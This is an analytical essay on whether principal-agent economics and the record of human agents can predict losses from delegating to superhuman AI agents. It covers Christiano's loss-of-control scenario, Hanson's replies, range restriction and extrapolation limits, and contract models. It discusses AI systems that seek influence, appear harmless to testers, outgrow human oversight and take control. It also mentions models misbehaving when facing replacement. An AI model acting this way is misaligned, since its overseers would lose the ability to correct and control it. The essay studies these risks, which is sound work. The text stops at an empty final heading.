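# Can the history of human agents predict the behaviour of superhuman AI agents?

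## Delegation, agency losses and the dispute over smarter agents

A principal is a person or body that delegates a task, and an agent is the person, organisation or AI system that carries it out. For example, shareholders delegate to managers, voters to legislators, and kings to generals. Delegation is useful because the agent has time, skill or knowledge that the principal lacks. It also leads to losses for much the same reason, since the principal can rarely see or judge everything the agent does. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have studied these losses for decades, and the historical evidence goes back much further. Some AI developers now hope to build agents more capable than any human, and people disagree about whether the record of human agents can be used to predict the losses from delegating to such systems.

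The standard modern treatment of agency losses is *Theory of the Firm*, by the economists Jensen and Meckling (1976). They wanted to explain why a company is worth less when its manager has outside shareholders than when he owns all of it. They split the cost of an agency relationship into three parts. The principal spends money on monitoring the agent. The agent may spend money on "bonding", which means guaranteeing that he will not harm the principal or will pay for any harm he does. The "residual loss" is the remaining damage to the principal from decisions that still differ from those that would serve him best. Jensen and Meckling open with Adam Smith's remark of 1776 that among directors who manage other people's money "negligence and profusion" must always prevail, more or less. They add that the same problem occurs in universities, unions, government bureaus and cooperatives.

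### A worked case

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a gold mine owner who hires one man to work the mine. A good find brings in $2,000 and a poor one $500. The man has a two-in-three chance of a good find if he works hard and a one-in-three chance if he shirks, so hard work yields $1,500 on average and shirking $1,000. The owner can see how much gold is found but not how hard the man works. On a fixed wage the man gains nothing by working hard, so he shirks. The owner foresees this and pays the lowest wage the example allows, zero, which leaves an expected profit of $1,000. If the owner instead promises $100 for a good find and nothing for a poor one, the man works hard and the expected profit rises to about $1,433.

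Agency loss is the difference between what the principal gets and what a perfectly loyal agent of the same ability would have delivered. In the same example, the $100 bonus is the smallest that makes hard work worthwhile for the man, and hard work raises his chance of earning it by one third, so he must need about $33 to make up for the effort. A perfectly loyal man would work hard for that $33 and leave the owner with $1,467. The agency loss is therefore $467 under the fixed wage and $33 under the bonus.

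Agency rent is what an agent earns above the least he would have accepted, because the principal cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Under the bonus, the man makes $67 on average for work he would have done for $33, so his rent is about $33. Under the fixed wage he collects no rent, yet the owner loses fourteen times as much. A principal may therefore lose a lot even when the agent gains very little.

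The words "of the same ability" in the definition separate disloyalty from incompetence. Rauba and colleagues instead measure agency loss from the best outcome the principal could want, so a loyal but incompetent agent also causes agency loss on their measure. Holding ability fixed also reveals an ambiguity in the claim that abler agents cost more. It could mean that the agency loss is larger in dollars, that it is a larger share of the possible yield, or that the principal ends up worse off than with a less able agent. Only the third would give the owner a reason to keep the less able man. Suppose he replaces that man with an engineer who could bring him $15,000 but hands over $13,000. The agency loss rises from $33 to $2,000, and it also rises as a share of what the mine could yield, but the owner is nine times better off.

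In the example, the worst the employee can do is shirk, which costs the owner $467. A real employee could also steal nuggets or sell the survey maps to a rival, and if there were no sheriff, he could seize the mine. After shirking or petty theft, the owner still has the mine and can replace the employee. A takeover removes both the mine and the power to dismiss anyone, and no bonus scheme or audit will restore them. Human history contains many examples of both kinds of loss, from padded expense accounts to palace coups. Economists have mostly studied losses that leave the owner in control, while much of the argument about AI concerns takeovers.

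### From Christiano's scenario to the present

The dispute began in March 2019, when Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that try to do what their principals want), published the blog post *What failure looks like*. He described people gradually losing control through systems they had put to work themselves, rather than the popular image of a malicious machine that seizes power by surprise.

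The first half of Christiano's scenario is about measurement. Trial and error works well only for goals that people can score quickly. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help him work out what he believes. Machine learning widens that gap because it searches an enormous number of strategies for whatever raises the score. In the scenario, automated companies come to earn their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and automated police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them. People notice and fix the measures for a while, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, so people hand that work over to machines as well. Many people grow richer during this period, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Christiano says that in the short term this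 would look much like corporate lobbying or principal-agent problems in human institutions.

The second half concerns systems that tend to expand their own influence. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well, and these systems would score well because good performance leads people to trust them with more. Testers who reward systems for seeming harmless may get systems that are good at seeming harmless. Overseers can root out influence-seeking systems only while they understand more than the systems do. After that, people have to automate the oversight, which then has the same weakness. Christiano writes that he does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default. People might lose control during a war or a serious cyberattack, when many automated systems fail together and recovery is no longer possible.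 They might also lose it quietly, with military leaders discovering that their orders are ignored.

Readers took this ending to be milder than Christiano meant. In his comments under the post, he counted control of the military as a central example of "influence" and agreed that his phrase about obvious destruction was an understatement. He also said that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. Two years later, in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, he compared the situation to having delegated the world's work to 100 billion employees. Past some point, the principals have nobody else to turn to, and the employees could stop them from reversing course. In the mine example, this would mean that something close to shirking came first and the owner eventually lost control of the mine.

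Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, replied in spring 2019 with *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He read the scenario as a forecast of enormous agency losses and rents, and objected that research on agency has not found that smarter agents are more of a problem, all else equal. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered in May that Hanson drew on economics, where institutions punish the worst betrayals, and left out politics, where regents and ministers have deposed the rulers they served.

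In February 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the principal-agent literature with this exchange in mind. They concluded that economists have rarely modelled an agent more capable than its principal, and that existing models therefore provide little evidence for or against Christiano's scenario. Christiano told them that ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario if AI systems accumulated them and later came into conflict with people.

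The disagreement has since spread to law and computer science. Rauba and colleagues want researchers to apply the tools designed for human agents to AI agents, and they treat AI systems that covertly pursue their own goals as a familiar case of hidden information and hidden action. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) accepts the same framework but argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make decisions people cannot interpret, at superhuman speed and scale. In one of his examples, a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, without specifying how often it must report back, whether it may hire other agents, or what it may do to make the money.

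This dispute rests on a more basic disagreement about whether AI agents have interests at all. Rauba and colleagues think some already do, and cite simulations in which models misbehaved when they faced replacement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes they have none, but finds that agency losses remain for two reasons: the principal cannot write down the whole objective, and the agent acts on information the principal never sees. On that account incentive pay "has no purchase", which leaves monitoring and built-in limits on what the agent can do. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) falls between the two. It reports experiments in which language models behave much like the utility maximisers of economics textbooks, but it compares the designer's instructions to an incomplete contract and concludes that nobody can be sure what the models maximise. The disagreement affects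 how much of the human record carries over to AI, because the mine owner's $100 bonus worked only because he knew what his employee wanted.

### Three differences and three views

A superhuman AI agent, meaning one better than any human at its work, would differ from every agent in the historical record in its ability, its subjection to shared institutions, and its mortality.

The historical record includes human agents who were much more capable than their principals. For example, a regent who is an ordinary adult is far more capable than the child king he serves. But the record includes no agent more capable than the most capable people, unless one counts large organisations.

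Human agents also live under the same institutions as the people they serve. A manager who steals from his employer has to spend the money in a society with courts and police, where people may hear what he did. Few of these pressures reach an AI agent directly. *Agent Contracts* (2026) points out that agents built on large language models typically exist for a single task and then disappear, so sanctions against the agent itself do not apply.

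A human usurper ages and has to worry about his heirs, whereas an AI system could in principle run indefinitely. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers agents that keep running after their principals die or lose the access keys, leaving nobody to monitor or dismiss the agents. Together with the single-task agents in *Agent Contracts*, these cases suggest that an AI agent's lifespan may be far shorter or far longer than the human career on which pensions, promotions and reputations depend.

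People can accept all three differences and still disagree about what follows. One view is that the human record still applies to AI agents, because agency losses have stayed modest across many kinds of agents and tasks, and that anyone who expects AI agents to break the pattern needs to explain why. Another is that the record can't settle the question, because it comes from agents of roughly human ability under common institutions and justifies neither confidence nor alarm about agents outside those conditions. A third is that superhuman agents would fail in ways no human agent could have attempted, so even a complete history of human failures would omit the failures that matter most.

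Four questions divide these views, and evidence bears on each of them:

- How wide is the human band? If the ablest human agents far exceed the least able, a trend within the band might tell us something about agents a little beyond it. If human agents differ only slightly, even a well-measured trend has a short reach.
- Do abler human agents cost their principals more? This is the nearest thing to a direct test that the record allows, provided one keeps apart the dollar loss, the share lost, and the principal's final position.
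- How much do institutions and mortality contribute? Losses may have stayed modest because of courts, rivals and old age, in which case the same record would be poor evidence about agents whom none of these restrain.
- What do AI agents show already? Today's systems lack a human lifespan and a human stake in the law, so their conduct can supply evidence that no history of managers and ministers contains.

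## What a narrow range of data can and cannot show

Suppose an economist had complete records of 400 human agents' ability and the share of the possible yield that each agent's principal lost. She could still go wrong in three ways if she used those records to predict the losses from a superhuman agent. The 400 might differ so little in ability that a real trend hardly showed, which statisticians call range restriction. The trend might change somewhere above the ability of the best agent, which is the usual danger of extrapolation. Or something that kept all 400 honest might never have varied among them, so comparing them could not reveal it. These problems have quite different remedies, though people tend to lump them together as "limited data", and a standard formula exists only for range restriction.

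### Agents who differ too little

*Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings* (Hunter, Schmidt and Le, 2006) explains range restriction with the example of graduate admissions. A university wants to know how well an entrance exam predicts performance among all applicants, but it has performance data only for the students it admitted. Most of them had high scores, so their scores vary less, and the correlation between score and performance is lower than it would be among all applicants.

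Psychologists have a correction for this, which Robert Thorndike published in 1949 as a development of work by Karl Pearson. It needs the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, for both groups. In the notation of Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, it runs:

R = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

Here r is the correlation in the narrow group, R is the correlation in the wider one, and U is the wider group's standard deviation divided by the narrow group's. Suppose the correlation between ability and loss is 0.10 among the economist's 400 agents, and the standard deviation of ability is twice as large in the whole workforce. Then rU is 0.20, the square root of 1.03 is about 1.01, and R is about 0.20. Larger correlations grow by a smaller factor. Brown and colleagues give an example with the same U in which 0.30 becomes 0.53.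 A correlation of zero stays at zero whatever U is.

A researcher needs nearly 800 agents for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10 at the usual significance threshold, but only about 200 for a correlation of 0.20. So when Hanson says that research has not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, the weight of that remark depends partly on how much the agents studied differed in intelligence.

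However, a correlation can weaken while the slope of the trend stays the same. Suppose losses rise by one percentage point for each standard deviation of ability in the whole workforce, and other factors scatter losses around this line with a standard deviation of five points. The correlation is 0.20 across the whole workforce, but 0.10 among agents with half the spread in ability, because the differences in ability are smaller and the scatter is the same. The slope is one point in both groups. Narrowing the range of ability does not bias the slope as long as the line is straight and the scatter is equally large all along it.

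A narrow range of ability does make the slope harder to measure. The standard error of a slope is the scatter divided by the spread in ability and by the square root of the number of agents, so halving the spread doubles the standard error. With 400 agents from the whole workforce, the standard error is 0.25 points, and the economist would typically conclude that the slope is between 0.5 and 1.5. With 400 agents from the narrow group, it is 0.5 points, and her interval would run from about zero to two. She would need 1,600 agents from the narrow group to recover the lost precision. Correcting the correlation wouldn't recover it because, as Brown and colleagues point out, the corrected figure is less biased but has a larger standard error.

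All of this holds only if agents entered the data because of their ability, not the losses they caused. Firms dismiss embezzlers and often keep quiet about it, so the worst losses may be missing from the records, which would flatten the slope. Chroniclers probably do the opposite, writing more about regents who seized the throne than about those who handed it over on time. Thorndike's formula does not correct for either bias.

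### The dispute over the size of the correction

Even for ordinary employees, researchers disagree about how much to correct a hiring test's "validity", the correlation between scores on the test and later job performance. Hunter and colleagues argued that the usual corrections were too small, and estimated that earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, had understated the correlation between general mental ability and job performance by about 25%.

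Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The correction requires the spread of scores among applicants, which published studies often omit. Many researchers never had this figure, because they tested people who already held the job and whom employers had chosen on some other basis, such as an interview. Meta-analysts nevertheless took values of U from studies of applicants, some of whom the employer had chosen by the test itself, and applied those values to every study in the pool.

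Sackett and colleagues calculated how much selection narrows the range of test scores. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test, the spread of scores among those hired falls to 60% of what it was, so U, the ratio of the original spread to the remaining spread, is 1.67. If the employer selects on something else that correlates with the test at 0.50 or less, at least 90% of the spread remains unless roughly nine applicants in ten are turned away. They found no common pair of selection methods that correlated much above 0.50. When they removed the corrections they thought unjustified, average validities fell by 0.10 to 0.20, though most of the methods that had ranked high still ranked high.

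Huy Le, who had worked on the 2006 paper, was among those who objected. In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale* (2023), Oh, Le and Roth argued that the correlation between the test and the real basis for hiring could plausibly reach 0.90. They also cited studies in which employers hired 30% of applicants or fewer, and said the 2022 paper's method of calculation understated the restriction. Sackett's group replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that they favour correction whenever the necessary information exists, but it usually doesn't in meta-analyses. They thought the situations Oh and colleagues described were uncommon.

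Neither side has persuaded the other. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity Coefficients*, trace part of the excess correction to analysts who used the national spread of scores instead of the spread among recent local applicants. *The need for considered estimation versus conservative estimation* (2025) still recommends correcting for every type of test and checking how much the results depend on the assumptions. Sackett's group seems to be right about the missing information, but that doesn't mean restriction was slight in every job where nobody measured it.

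*Hocus pocus and hydraulics functions*, a commentary on the same dispute, raises the more basic question of what the unrestricted population is. For graduate admissions, the question has a definite answer, at least in principle, which is the people who applied. The university could even admit some low scorers and see how they did. Similarly, an economist who has studied only chief executives could correct her figures to cover managers in general, and would learn something about human agents by doing so.

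The formula that corrects a correlation for a narrow range of data requires the spread in ability of the wider population from which the sample was selected. Humans were not selected from a larger group of mostly far abler agents whose spread is known. An analyst would therefore have to make up U, the ratio of the wider group's spread to the sample's, and that choice would determine the result. A correlation of 0.10 becomes 0.20 if U is 2, 0.45 if U is 5 and 0.71 if U is 10. The formula also assumes that the straight line seen among humans continues through the wider group, which is what the dispute over AI agents is about.

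### Beyond the ablest agent in the data

*The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, by the political scientists King and Zeng (2006), examines what happens when researchers ask a question far outside their data. In one example, a model estimates that an extra year of education raises annual income by $1,000. It therefore predicts that ten more years would add $10,000 and fifty more would add $50,000. The last figure is silly, but the software calculates it in the same way as the others and gives no warning. Confidence intervals do get wider further from the data, but they are calculated on the assumption that the model is correct, so they leave out the possibility that the relationship changes shape.

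The term for this weakness is model dependence, the extent to which an estimate rests on the chosen equation and not on the data. King and Zeng proved that the scope for it increases with distance. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, which both predict the agency loss for an agent of ability x. Let X* be a point in the middle of the data where the models fit about equally well and give nearly the same prediction. Now assume that each model has a maximum steepness: between any two points, g₁ changes by no more than L₁ per unit of distance, and g₂ by no more than L₂. Write ‖x − X*‖ for the distance from the middle of the data to the agent in question. Over that distance g₁ can move by at most L₁·‖x − X*‖ and g₂ by at most L₂·‖x − X*‖. The predictions separate fastest when one model climbs and the other falls, so at x they can differ by no more than about

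(L₁ + L₂)·‖x − X*‖

This is an upper limit, so two models may agree far outside the data, and both may be right. The proof shows only that the room for disagreement grows in proportion to distance, even when both models fit well near X*. Searching for a better model with the same data does not help, because there are no data at x to test the candidates against. King and Zeng conclude that a researcher needs better data, better theory or a different question.

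A good theory can support predictions far beyond the range of the observed data. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because they understand why the Earth and Moon move as they do. Someone who understood equally well why agents betray their principals could apply that understanding to agents more capable than any human, but fitting a curve to the data doesn't provide it.

The assumption about steepness, which mathematicians call the Lipschitz condition, rules out sudden jumps, but real agents might produce one. A foreman could serve the mine owner faithfully for years and then, once he had enough armed friends, take the mine. As the foreman's strength grew, the owner's loss would jump from almost nothing to everything, too steeply for any finite L. King and Zeng can allow for a jump if the analyst already knows where it occurs and includes it among the explanatory variables.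 Otherwise two models could make the same predictions throughout the data and completely different ones just beyond it, so the proof understates the danger for agents like this foreman.

King and Zeng also offered tests for deciding whether a question lies too far from the data. One uses the convex hull, which for a single variable is the range from the lowest to the highest value observed. For two variables, it is the polygon formed by stretching a rubber band around all the data points. They tried the test on a widely used dataset on the collapse of states. Asking what would have happened if Poland had become an autocracy in 1990 falls inside the hull, because the data include autocracies much like Poland. Asking the same about Canada in 1996 falls outside, because the data include many autocracies and some countries that resemble Canada, but no autocracies that resemble Canada. When they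 imagined every full democracy as an autocracy and vice versa, only 28.4% of 5,814 cases fell inside the hull.

Sambanis and Michaelides (2008), in *A Comment on Diagnostic Tools for Counterfactual Inference*, objected that the tests are too severe. They simulated datasets in which extrapolation posed no risk of bias and found that the tests often flagged a problem anyway, especially when there were few data points relative to the number of variables. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, replied that such data really are sparse. With ten variables, each divided into ten bands, it takes ten billion observations to have one for every combination.

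King and Zeng also said that their critics had avoided the problem by assuming they knew the population the data came from. Suppose a variable takes the values 0, 1 and 3 in the sample, and someone asks what would happen at 200. An analyst who assumes that the values come from a distribution over all whole numbers from zero up can count 200 as within range, though nobody has observed a value near it. King and Zeng end with Mark Twain's calculation about the lower Mississippi, which had been shrinking by 1.3 miles a year. On that trend, the river would have been over 1.3 million miles long a million years earlier and would be a mile and three-quarters long in another 742 years.

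The reply concedes that the critics' approach can be reasonable for a researcher who is sure of the population, the shape of the relationship and its stability. Few researchers are sure of all three. The critics' objection concerns false alarms in data with many variables and does not affect the proof. It also does little to support extrapolating to superhuman agents, because if ability is one of the variables, an agent more able than every human lies outside the hull by definition.

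### Two curves that agree on every human

An invented example shows how large the disagreement can become. Let x be an agent's ability, in standard deviations above the human average, and suppose that two economists have studied the same human agents. One believes that principals always lose 5% of the possible yield. The other believes that the loss in percent is

5 + 50/(1 + e^−(x−10))

This S-shaped curve stays close to 5 for low values of x, rises steeply around x = 10 and levels off at 55.

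| Ability (x) | Constant loss | S-shaped loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5.00% |
| 3 | 5% | 5.05% |
| 5 | 5% | 5.33% |
| 8 | 5% | 10.96% |
| 10 | 5% | 30.00% |
| 20 | 5% | 55.00% |

The two predictions differ by less than 0.05 percentage points at x = 3, a level that about one person in 740 exceeds, and by 50 percentage points at x = 20. If other causes scatter losses by five points, as in the earlier example, the economists would need about 48,000 agents at x = 3 to tell their curves apart with reasonable confidence. They would have to search a population of roughly 35 million to find that many people of such ability.

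Even an enormous human dataset could prove that losses were rising without showing whether they would end up small or ruinous. Another S-shaped curve, which adds at most 5 points instead of 50 and has its midpoint at 7.7 instead of 10, gives the same loss at x = 3 to within a thousandth of a point. At x = 20 it predicts a loss of 10%, while the original S-shaped curve predicts 55%. Data from three or four agents at x = 8 would distinguish the original pair of curves better than data from the 48,000 humans.

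King and Zeng's bound is of little practical use here because it depends on knowing how steep the curves get. The S-shaped curve is steepest at x = 10, where it gains 12.5 points per standard deviation. With that slope, the bound allows the two predictions to differ by as much as 250 points at x = 20, which is no help when the loss cannot exceed 100%. With the steepest slope visible up to x = 3, the bound is less than one point, which is too low by a factor of more than fifty.

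None of this makes the S-shaped curve likely, since no evidence favours it, and an economist can fairly say that the constant is simpler. But the economist's prediction at x = 20 then rests on simplicity rather than on the thousands of human observations.

### What twenty standard deviations would mean

In the example, ability is treated as a length that can be measured past the end of the human range, but intelligence tests only rank people against each other. A test publisher gives the questions to a sample of people, usually a few thousand, and ranks their results. It then converts each rank into the score at that rank on a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 therefore means that a person did better than about 98% of people, and 145, three standard deviations above average, means better than all but one in 740.

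An IQ of 400 would be twenty standard deviations above the mean. Read as a rank, this is about one person in 10^88, but only some 100 billion people have ever lived. The ablest of seven billion people would be at about 6.3 standard deviations, and the ablest in a sample of a few thousand would be below four. Higher scores don't correspond to any actual people, so saying that an AI system has an IQ of 400 conveys little more than that it beats everybody.

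Ranks also don't show how far apart neighbours are. The increase in what a person can do between 100 and 115 may differ from the increase between 145 and 160. Stretching or squeezing the upper part of the scale would leave everybody's rank unchanged, but it could move the sharp rise at x = 10 to 7 or to 100, or turn it into a gentle slope. The distance in King and Zeng's bound has the same problem if its units come from ranks.

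Some measures keep their meaning beyond the level of the best human, such as the time an agent needs for a task, its error rate or how often it beats a given opponent. But each covers one kind of work. An AI system may be far better than every human at one task and worse than a trainee at another, and a single variable for "ability" would hide that difference. An economist would do better to choose one of these measures for the work she has in mind and state in its units how far beyond the human record she is extrapolating.

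### Causes that never vary

Researchers who compare sick people with healthy ones cannot detect a cause to which everyone has had the same exposure, as the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose pointed out in his paper *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*. *Public Health Classics*, a commentary on the paper, uses smoking as its example. If everyone in a population had smoked the same number of cigarettes, a study of that population would not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer, even if smoking caused nearly all the cases.

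To estimate the effect of a factor, a statistician divides how much it varies together with the outcome by how much it varies overall. Halving the factor's spread doubles the standard error, but data on four times as many agents can make up for that. If the factor never varies, the calculation becomes zero divided by zero, which has no answer however many agents are included. Four million agents who all face the same courts therefore provide no more information about the effect of those courts than 400 do.

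Suppose each of the economist's 400 agents could go to prison for theft, and the average loss was 5%. The agents may have been decent people who would have behaved the same without prisons, or they might otherwise have taken 65%. The records fit both explanations, because the average already includes any effect the prisons had.

A cause that is constant across the data can also hide a trend. Perhaps abler agents steal more only where nobody can punish them. Among 400 agents who all face punishment, losses would then not rise with ability, and the economist would correctly estimate a slope of zero. But she would be wrong to apply that estimate to an agent that nobody can punish.

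Rose adds that studies of this kind identify "markers of susceptibility", the traits that make one person fall ill and another stay well under the same exposure. Similarly, a study of embezzlers might find that cashiers who gamble steal more than other cashiers. That would be true and useful to an employer, but it would not explain why most cashiers, including most of those who gamble, don't steal.

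The solution is to compare populations that differ in the factor. Investigators can do this for smoking because some groups smoke much less than others. Historians can do it to some extent for institutions, which have differed between countries and centuries, but not for mortality, because every human agent has been mortal. King and Zeng's tests check only the variables that the analyst lists, so they can miss such a gap. If she lists ability and pay but leaves out lifespan, the tests will place an immortal AI agent of ordinary human ability well inside the data.

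## The view that the human record carries over to AI

King and Zeng allowed that a good theory can support predictions far outside the data, and Robin Hanson's case relies largely on such a theory, the principal-agent theory used in economics. Economists specify what a principal and an agent each want, know and can do, and then work out how much the principal loses. If these models explain the losses human agents cause, and nothing in them depends on the agent being human, they should cover AI agents too. The narrow range of human ability would then matter less.

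In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson expects that when people do twice as much and get about twice the value from it, they will lose about twice as much through agency failures, and their agents will collect about twice as much rent. A more capable AI agent would then cost its principal more in dollars, but the principal would keep the same share of a larger total. Hanson calls this scaling plausible but offers no measurements.

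As with the engineer at the gold mine, the principal can still gain if losses grow faster than that. Suppose she now loses one seventh of what a loyal agent would deliver, and AI agents raise the loss to four sevenths. Her share halves, from six sevenths to three sevenths, so she breaks even if the total doubles. If the total grows tenfold, she is worse off only if she loses more than 91% of it. Hanson took Christiano to be predicting losses on that scale, and knew of no research on agency that supported the prediction.

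### A contract with a bounded rent

A standard model shows why economists usually find modest rents. The agent can make an effort that costs him 10 and raises a project's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8. As in the gold mine example, the principal sees only the result and can't fine the agent, so she offers a bonus b for success.

If the agent tries, he expects 0.8b − 10. If he doesn't, he expects 0.4b. He therefore tries only if

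0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, which means b ≥ 25

The principal offers 25. The agent's expected pay is 0.8 × 25 = 20, his effort costs him 10, and his rent is the remaining 10. More generally, if effort costs c and the chance of success is p with effort and q without it, the rent is

c·q / (p − q)

This formula doesn't include the value of the project. If success is worth 100, a loyal agent would work for 10 and leave the principal with 70. Under the bonus, the principal gets 60, so the agency loss is 10. If success were worth a million, she would still lose only 10. If it were worth less than 50, the bonus would cost her more than it brought in, so she would let the agent coast without one. Her loss would then be below 10. Hanson's proportional growth appears when the cost of effort rises with the stakes. If success is worth 200 and effort costs 20, the rent is 20 and the principal gets 120.

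The calculation doesn't include intelligence either. The agent compares two numbers and picks the larger, and a more intelligent agent would pick the same one. Hanson makes this point about the whole field, whose models typically assume "perfectly rational and thus infinitely smart agents" and still typically produce limited rents and losses.

Ability can enter the model only by changing c, p or q. It can raise or lower the rent, but none of the following examples looks catastrophic. An agent who finds the work half as hard collects a rent of 5. An agent who succeeds 50% of the time without trying, but still only 80% of the time when he tries, collects about 17 and leaves the principal with 53 instead of 60. If his talent also made success certain whenever he tried, the rent would return to 10 and the principal would get 80.

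Two assumptions keep the loss small. One is that the principal knows everything the agent could do. Suppose the agent can also fake a success, at a cost of 2, and the principal has never thought of this. Faking earns him 23 and working earns him 10, so he fakes, and she pays him 25 and gets nothing in return. If the fake also does damage, nothing in the model limits how much. Intelligence could therefore matter a great deal by letting the agent think of more options, but the model treats those options as fixed.

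The other assumption is that somebody enforces the contract. The agent hands over a project worth 100 and accepts 25 for it. If he could keep the project and no court could stop him, the promise of 25 would not make him hand it over. When both assumptions hold, a sensible principal does at least as well as she would by offering no bonus, because she would never propose a contract that left her worse off. These assumptions therefore rule out the disasters that worry Christiano, whatever numbers the model uses.

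### Would competition remove the rent?

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, questioned in 2020 whether imperfect monitoring produces rents. He argued that competing agents should bid down their wages until no rent remained. He also cited a model from a lecture in which the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the agent earns no rent, even though the principal can't observe the agent's effort. He thought that if rents survive only where competition is weak, they look more like monopoly profits, and AI systems might not earn them.

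In the contract above, the principal already makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the agent still earns 10. Competition between agents doesn't help the principal either. Suppose a rival offers to do the job for a bonus of 20. He would expect a payoff of 6 if he tried and 8 if he didn't, so he wouldn't try. With a success worth 100, the principal would expect 32 from him, compared with 60 from the agent on a bonus of 25. She turns down the lower bid because no agent will try for a bonus of less than 25.

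The rent does disappear if agents can pay for the job. An agent who pays 10 at the start and then works for the bonus of 25 ends up with no rent, and the principal gets 70, as much as from a loyal agent. Competing agents would bid up to that price. A bonus of 15 with a fine of 10 for failure has the same effect. Wei Dai is therefore right about agents who have something to forfeit, and many textbook models set no minimum on the agent's pay. His objection fails for agents with nothing to forfeit, because the principal can motivate them only with the bonus. Carlier and Davidson had written that agents inevitably extract some rents, and after his comment they weakened this to say that AI agents could.

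An AI developer can copy a system cheaply, so competition among AI agents might be intense. But an agent that exists for a single task and owns nothing can't put down a deposit. To earn this kind of rent, such an agent would also have to want something the principal can withhold, such as computing time.

### What makes agency harder

Hanson lists the conditions that, according to research, tend to make agency relations more difficult:

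- The agent knows and does more that neither the principal nor other agents can see.
- Information about outcomes is noisier.
- Luck has more influence on whether effort leads to results.
- Principals and agents are more impatient and more averse to risk.
- Agents are more unusual, and so presumably harder to replace.
- Principals can threaten more extreme outcomes.
- Agents can coordinate more easily.

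The worked contract is consistent with Hanson's claim about luck. If effort raised the chance of success only from 0.7 to 0.8, the rent would be 70 instead of 10. The contract goes against his claim about threats, because being able to fine the agent removed the rent. Hanson doesn't explain the claim about threats, and it may depend on features this simple model leaves out.

The agent's intelligence is not on the list. Christiano replied that most researchers would treat a more intelligent agent as one with more information, so intelligence would fall under the first item. Hanson answered that only certain kinds of information cause trouble, such as what the agent knows about his own ability and effort, and that there is no obvious reason why smarter agents would have more information of those kinds. He added that, in human experience, smarter agents don't seem to be worse agents.

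Christiano seems to have the stronger argument in this exchange. A principal who can't follow an engineer's calculations can't tell whether he has done them carefully, even if he shows her every page. The gap in their abilities is enough to hide his effort from her. Hanson came close to the same view in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), where he wrote that an AI system whose tasks its owners "cannot easily track or understand" may become freer to serve itself. He expected owners to respond with incentives, as they do with human managers.

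How well people can check the work may therefore matter more than how intelligent the agent is. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 447*, *Some Simple Economics of AGI* supposes that machines do the vast majority of the economy's tasks. It concludes that people's ability to control and benefit from such an economy would depend on how they allocate their capacity for monitoring and verification. If checking becomes scarce, Hanson's list implies that agency problems will get harder, even if intelligence has no separate effect.

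The point about perfectly rational agents is also weaker than it looks, because the principal in the same models is usually perfectly rational too, so there is no ability gap between them. Hanson has said that models with less rational principals exist and don't show huge added rents, though a reader who asked him for examples could not find any. A commenter on Armstrong's reply to Hanson, *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, noted that the literature would also have "not found" smarter agents to be more of a problem if nobody had modelled the question.

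### The burden of argument

Hanson puts the burden of argument on those who think AI differs radically from the cases in "our large and robust agency literatures". He asked anyone who thinks that relative intelligence creates large agency problems to produce a model that shows it. He never claimed that the literature proves AI rents will be modest. When Carlier and Davidson described him as believing that it provides strong evidence against very high rents, he objected and quoted his original sentence about the burden of argument.

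It is reasonable to expect the human record to carry over to AI, and the case is stronger than the gaps in the models might suggest. Economists have applied the same few ideas to sharecroppers, chief executives, insurers and civil servants, who differ in many ways. A theory that has worked across so much variety deserves some trust in the next case. Even Kolt, who has doubts about the remedies, counts the theory among the "robust analytic frameworks" for the problem.

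When critics objected to the models' assumptions, Hanson called the complaint generic. He wrote that thousands of critiques say economic theory rests on unproven assumptions and that its conclusions are sensitive to them, and that anyone could say the same about any theory. His more specific argument concerned unawareness, where the principal doesn't know that the agent could take some action. He argued that real agency relations must already contain plenty of unawareness, and that economists would have had every reason to add it to their models if models without it were failing to explain a large share of real agency problems. In his view, critics must therefore either show that AI would bring unawareness of a different type or scale, or accept that modelling it would be a useful addition to the research.

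Hanson's reply works against a critic who merely lists things the models omit, since every model omits nearly everything. It works less well against someone who shows that the answer depends on one assumption and gives a reason to expect AI agents to violate it. In the worked contract, changing the probabilities altered the rent but left the principal free to refuse a bad deal. Adding one action she hadn't thought of removed the limit on her loss. Hanson can still say that human agents also surprise their principals and that most principals survive. The dispute is then about how much larger the surprises from AI agents would be, and the models can't settle that because the modeller chooses the list of actions.

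Hanson was also unpersuaded by Armstrong's examples of rulers deposed by the people who served them. He replied that a few such cases are hardly evidence that agency problems are larger on average when agents are smarter. He was right, because a claim about averages requires comparing more and less able agents. But on Armstrong's main point, about institutions, Hanson conceded that the literature usually doesn't model norms and laws.

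### Hanson's position since 2023

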